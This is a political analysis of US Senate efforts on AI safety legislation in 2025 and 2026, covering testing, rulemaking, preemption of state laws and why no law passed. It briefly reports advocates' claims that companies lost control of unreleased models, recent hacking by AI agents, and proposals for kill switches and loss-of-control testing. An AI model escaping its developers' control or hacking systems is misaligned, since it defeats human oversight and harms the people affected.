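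### The rival positions

#### Trump and Johnson

President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. After speaking with him, Thune believed Trump wanted the companies to work out how to secure their systems, with guidance from experts. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson feared that the country would lose its edge over China if there were a moratorium on AI development.

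The best argument for this position is that developers know their models better than officials do and can change a safety test as soon as they find a new problem, whereas a law might require methods that soon go out of date. Johnson said that Congress was not the expert because it was not inside the laboratories. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested a compromise in which the industry would write its rules first and Congress could then turn some of them into law so that violators faced consequences.

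Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but competition makes pure self-regulation difficult because a company that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace that month. Johnson did not rule out legislation, and conceded that "we may need to do something".

#### Cantwell

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach. She wants binding federal standards and independent testing, with scientists at the national laboratories checking whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. In October 2026 she released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

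Twenty organizations made a fuller case for binding standards in a letter to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 16 (ARI, 2026). They argued that AI companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Without required disclosure, they said, neither the public nor Congress could tell whether the companies were keeping their own safety promises.

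The signers wanted enforceable government standards and independent audits of models, both applied before a company used a model internally. The timing is a strong point, because a rule that applies only at public release would not prevent an accident inside the laboratory. But the letter did not say what the standards should contain, which is probably the hardest part to work out.

#### Hawley and Blumenthal

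Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, who had helped hold up AV START, proposed an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make it more reliable. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

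Most AI companies lack the deep knowledge of nuclear weapons that the Energy Department's laboratories have. A federal program would also give Congress evidence about AI models from a source other than their makers. Senators who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still support the program, since its tests would help settle the question.

### The points of dispute

#### Voluntary or mandatory testing

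Pre-deployment testing checks a model's safety before its developer releases it. Thune's draft made this testing voluntary for companies, while Democrats wanted to require it. Thune's reason seems to be his general view that Congress should mitigate the worst threats with a light touch and avoid slowing American companies down.

One objection to voluntary testing is that a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer. Klobuchar, Thune's partner on the bill, said she was working toward "requiring developers to work with government experts" on testing, so the bill's main sponsors had not agreed on whether it should be mandatory. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI's recommendations included mandatory review of models, which makes it harder to argue that a testing requirement would be too much for the industry. The costs of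 testing could hurt small companies more than large ones, but the draft covered only the most advanced models, which few small companies make.

The record of voluntary testing would help settle this by showing how many frontier models companies submitted before release, how long the tests took, and how often government experts found a danger the company had missed. A requirement would change little and add little burden if companies already submitted nearly every model, but Thune's approach would fail in the most important cases if they withheld the riskiest ones.

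#### Rulemaking authority for the Commerce Department

Cantwell wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department the authority to write binding rules. Thune worried that this could give the executive branch too much power. He had made a similar argument about the FCC and net neutrality in 2015.

But his objection is weaker here, because his earlier AI bill would have given the Commerce Department some of this power. Both versions of the bill required the commerce secretary to issue testing standards for critical-impact systems, which companies would have had to meet. The standards had to be practicable and objective, and the secretary had to take public comments first. Thune could reasonably accept that limited power and still oppose a general power over frontier models, but he would need to explain which limits Cantwell's proposal lacked.

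The 2026 draft would also give the executive considerable power without general rules. Officials could demand proof of a company's precautions, send auditors and try to block a model. If no rule defined "reasonable" steps, they would decide case by case, which could make it easier to favor one company over another. With published rules, every developer would know in advance what it had to do. The courts would provide some protection, but only after a dispute had begun. In July, the AI developer Anthropic objected to giving the department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, although it wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

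Thune's side also has the practical argument that agencies write rules slowly, and that a department under a president who calls the danger a hoax might write weak rules or none. The best evidence would be how long agencies took to write standards for other fast-changing technologies, and whether those standards were still useful when they took effect.

#### Preemption

The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, including, according to one Senate aide, help with nuclear or biological weapons. Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz in 2025 that complying with 50 different sets of rules was hard to imagine, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Developers usually release the same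 model nationwide, so one state's safety rule can in effect bind the whole country.

Thune supported preemption in AV START but has been more cautious about it for AI. During a 2025 dispute over a moratorium on state AI laws, he said negotiators were looking for something "that works but preserves states' rights", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*.

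Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Those who signed the letter that ARI published went further. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could add to, and warned Congress not to exchange strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The five Democrats who held up AV START had much the same fear about self-driving cars.

Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The moratorium was much broader than the 2026 draft, so some of these opponents might accept preemption limited to weapons risks. Another compromise, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The preemption would then lapse unless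 Congress renewed it.

The patchwork argument depends on whether the state laws conflict. If a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest, the burden of having many laws is modest, though the strictest state would then be setting the rule for everyone. The case for a single federal rule is much stronger if one state requires something that another forbids. The state laws that would lose force can't be compared with the federal duty that would replace them until a text is published.

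## AI legislation under Thune as Majority Leader, 2025 and 2026

Thune took control of the Senate's schedule in January 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models, though it had passed narrower technology laws. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a provision that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, so they had to tie this moratorium to federal money. Cruz's first version in June would have denied states that regulated AI their share of a $42 billion program to extend broadband access. The version that reached the floor applied the condition to $500 million in new money, although Cantwell argued that its wording still put the larger program at risk.

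Thune supported the moratorium to keep regulation light, and he left it in the text he brought to the floor. But some Republican senators opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and Hawley objected to shielding technology companies from state laws. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day.

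Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Tillis voted to keep it. Thune and Cruz voted to remove it.

The margin overstates Senate opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters gained nothing by publicly opposing their own governors. Thune also had to protect the larger bill, which would have failed if one more Republican had opposed it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie after three Republicans voted no.

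### Preemption and the 2025 defense bill

The White House and House Republican leaders tried again in November. Trump called on Congress to set a single federal standard for AI, in the annual defense bill or a separate one. The Senate had already passed its version of the defense bill 77 to 20 in October (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025), so supporters of preemption needed House and Senate negotiators to add it to the final text.

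Thune did not push hard for this. He called the idea controversial, and he made his remark about finding something that "preserves states' rights" during this second attempt. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the provision would not go into the defense bill and that Republicans would look for another way to pass it.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition in July. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so companies that wanted preemption still needed Congress.

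### The technology bills that passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025 and the House by 409 to 2 in April. Trump signed it on May 19. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could misuse the removal process to take down lawful material, because platforms under a short deadline would tend to delete content before checking it.

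Like Thune's robocall law, the act requires companies to deal with an existing harm that hardly anyone defends. It also took almost no floor time.

The GENIUS Act took much more effort. It regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. In May 2025, Democrats who had been open to the bill withheld their votes and demanded changes, and the first attempt to take it up failed 48 to 49. Thune switched his vote to no because Senate rules let only a member of the winning side ask for another vote. Negotiators changed the text, and eleven days later the Senate agreed to take up the bill. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 in June, and it became law in July.

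This is the best evidence of how Thune could use his control of the Senate floor to advance a bill he wanted. He scheduled a vote before he was sure of winning, learned from the defeat what different Democrats needed, and brought the bill back. He did not try this with an AI safety bill.

The Senate also passed a bill in January 2026 that would let people sue over AI-made sexual deepfakes of them. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the House had not taken up the bill by mid-November.

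### The talks of September 2026

Concern in Congress about AI rose sharply in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their own products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Thune to discuss AI safety before issuing his own public warning. The two also discussed Thune's bill. Thune described the call to Kight but did not say whether it changed his mind about anything in the bill.

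Thune also spoke privately with Trump as the subject was getting "pretty hot", and came away believing that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was reacting in part to public "paranoia and noise". Trump sounded much firmer in public. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Kight and colleagues reported that he insisted on having sole authority to regulate it. Thune is the only source for the private conversation, and he had a reason to sound hopeful, since senators would be less willing to negotiate a bill they expected Trump to veto.

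On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the AI safety bill the following week. By the next day, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), they were arguing over how far it should go, though it was still the AI bill most likely to advance that year.

Thune spoke with Klobuchar on the night of Saturday, September 12. He returned to Washington on Monday after a five-week break and told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" on AI. He said he was working with Cruz to introduce the bill "hopefully soon". On Tuesday he was less confident and wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction" with everything else going on. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

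Other senators wanted votes on existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their federal testing program. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. They pointed to the recent hacking by AI agents and argued that companies' own evaluations were not enough.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a smaller bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. He planned to seek unanimous consent for it on September 16. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.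 Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

Thune and Klobuchar meanwhile looked for more Democratic support. On September 23 Thune said Klobuchar was trying to recruit Chris Coons of Delaware and Cantwell as sponsors before introducing the bill. But the two sides still disagreed over mandatory testing and rulemaking authority. Six days later Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the Commerce Committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

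Around the end of the month Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board, but Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate passed two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service. Only Thune, as majority leader, could realistically have given the AI bill the floor time to overcome the objection, and Cruz was his partner on a competing bill.

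The data centers that run AI models use so much power that many voters feared higher electricity bills, and Republicans wanted to show that they were dealing with the problem. Thune had said he was open to a Senate vote on some version of the House's Ratepayer Protection Act. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described an electricity-cost measure as "relatively toothless" and as the only AI-related action that Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

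### Why no AI safety law passed

#### Trump and the House

Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. His opposition also gave Republican senators a reason to avoid the subject weeks before an election. Yet Thune, Cruz and Hawley all kept working on AI bills after Trump had called the danger a hoax. His opposition probably made a bill less worth pursuing, since Thune would have had to use scarce floor time on something the president might not sign.

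The House was a more immediate obstacle. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which lasted until after Election Day. Even Obernolte, the main Republican sponsor of an AI bill in the House, doubted that more weeks in session in September would help. A Senate vote that month could have put pressure on the House but could not have produced a law before the election.

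#### The 60-vote threshold and the disputes with Democrats

The sponsors of Thune's AI bill never introduced it in that Congress, so it never faced a filibuster. The 60-vote threshold for ending one still influenced the talks. Republicans controlled the Commerce Committee and could probably have approved a bill there without Democratic support, but on the floor they would have needed seven votes from outside the party. Cruz therefore wanted an agreement before a markup.

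Cruz attributed the delay to the lack of bipartisan agreement, which was the immediate cause of the standstill. Democrats wanted stronger requirements and Thune wanted weaker ones. Either side could have settled by giving way, so it would be unfair to blame Democrats alone. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that each party was also divided internally. Among Republicans, Hawley and Johnson were far apart.

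#### The calendar and Thune's choices

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican whip, defended Thune's schedule. He told Roll Call that he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote", and mentioned the short work period and the party's other priorities. This was a reasonable answer for September, because the Senate had only a few weeks before the elections and a contested bill can take a week or more of floor time.

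Barrasso's answer is weaker for the period before that. The Commerce Committee had approved Thune's earlier AI bill in July 2024, under a Democratic majority, so he became leader with a text that members of both parties had already worked on. Twenty months later, he and Klobuchar still had not reintroduced it. They had good reason to rewrite it for frontier models, but Thune set the Senate's agenda during those months. He could have asked Cruz for a markup in 2025, early enough to try again if the bill failed the first time, as he did with stablecoins.

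Hawley and Blumenthal's complaint is therefore partly right. Thune could have scheduled a vote on their testing program, which was narrower than his own bill, and the vote would have shown where senators stood. He might reply, with some justification, that a losing vote would have hardened both sides' positions and spoiled the talks with Klobuchar, but the talks stalled anyway.

The bill stopped in September because of the dispute with Democrats, and because Thune had started late, there was no time left to resolve it. Trump's role is harder to judge. It would become clearer if he had to sign or veto a bill with strong support in both parties.

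### The election and the lame-duck session

Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and their majority in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Thune reelected as Senate GOP leader after brutal midterm losses* (2026). Democrats also won the House. A group of Republican senators tried to postpone the party's leadership election by at least a week, but their colleagues voted them down 31 to 15 in a closed meeting. Kight's *John Thune reelected as Senate GOP leader despite midterm angst* (2026) reported that Thune then won another two years as leader by acclamation on November 10. Nobody ran against him, though the 15 votes were a sign of unhappiness after the losses. Barrasso stays on as whip.

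Cruz had said an AI markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. During that session, Thune prioritized keeping the government open past December 11. On December 3 he took a first procedural step toward combining short-term funding with the defense bill, a farm bill and other measures. He said the defense bill could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

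Four days later he defended the plan, saying "we are out of time" to pass the bills one by one. He said the package would advance bills that both parties had already agreed on in the committees of both chambers. His own AI bill did not have that agreement. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) listed health care changes and a renewal of surveillance powers among the other candidates for the package, but no safety law for AI models.

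The defense bill may still include smaller technology provisions. AI was a main subject of the House and Senate versions, as part of efforts to counter China, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). Senators had also included a bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in a set of proposed changes to the Senate version. It would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. That bill concerns platforms generally, not AI safety.

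As of December 7, negotiators had not released the package's text, and it was uncertain whether there would be a package. The Senate canceled a procedural vote planned for that evening. House Republican leaders preferred a bill that would fund the government through March 19 and do nothing else. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called Thune's plan a "Mega-Omnibus" and "a mess". If the funding-only bill passed instead, supporters of the technology provisions would have to attach them to another bill before the Congress ended on January 3, or reintroduce them in the next Congress.

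### What Thune can do from the minority

Thune will lose the power to decide which bills reach the floor, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line to chair it. She could hold hearings and a markup on her own framework for catastrophic risks, and the new majority leader could bring it to a vote even if Thune opposed it.

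But Thune will still be able to block an AI bill. Republicans held 53 seats before the election, so seven losses would leave them with 46, and 41 senators are enough to prevent the 60 votes needed to end debate. Democrats would need about six Republican votes. Thune can also refuse to let bills that both parties broadly support pass quickly, which would make the majority spend floor time on them.

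Thune can use those votes to bargain as well as to obstruct. He could offer Republican support for binding rules in exchange for preemption of state laws, or accept mandatory testing if Congress kept the Commerce Department's powers narrow. His relationship with Trump strengthens his position, because a Democratic Congress would still need the president's signature. Thune may be the person best placed to get that signature if he was right that Trump was not firmly opposed.

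But Thune's control over Republican votes has limits. Hawley has already joined a Democrat in supporting federal testing, and Kennedy has his own safety bill. A Democratic bill that attracted those two and four other Republicans could pass the Senate without Thune.
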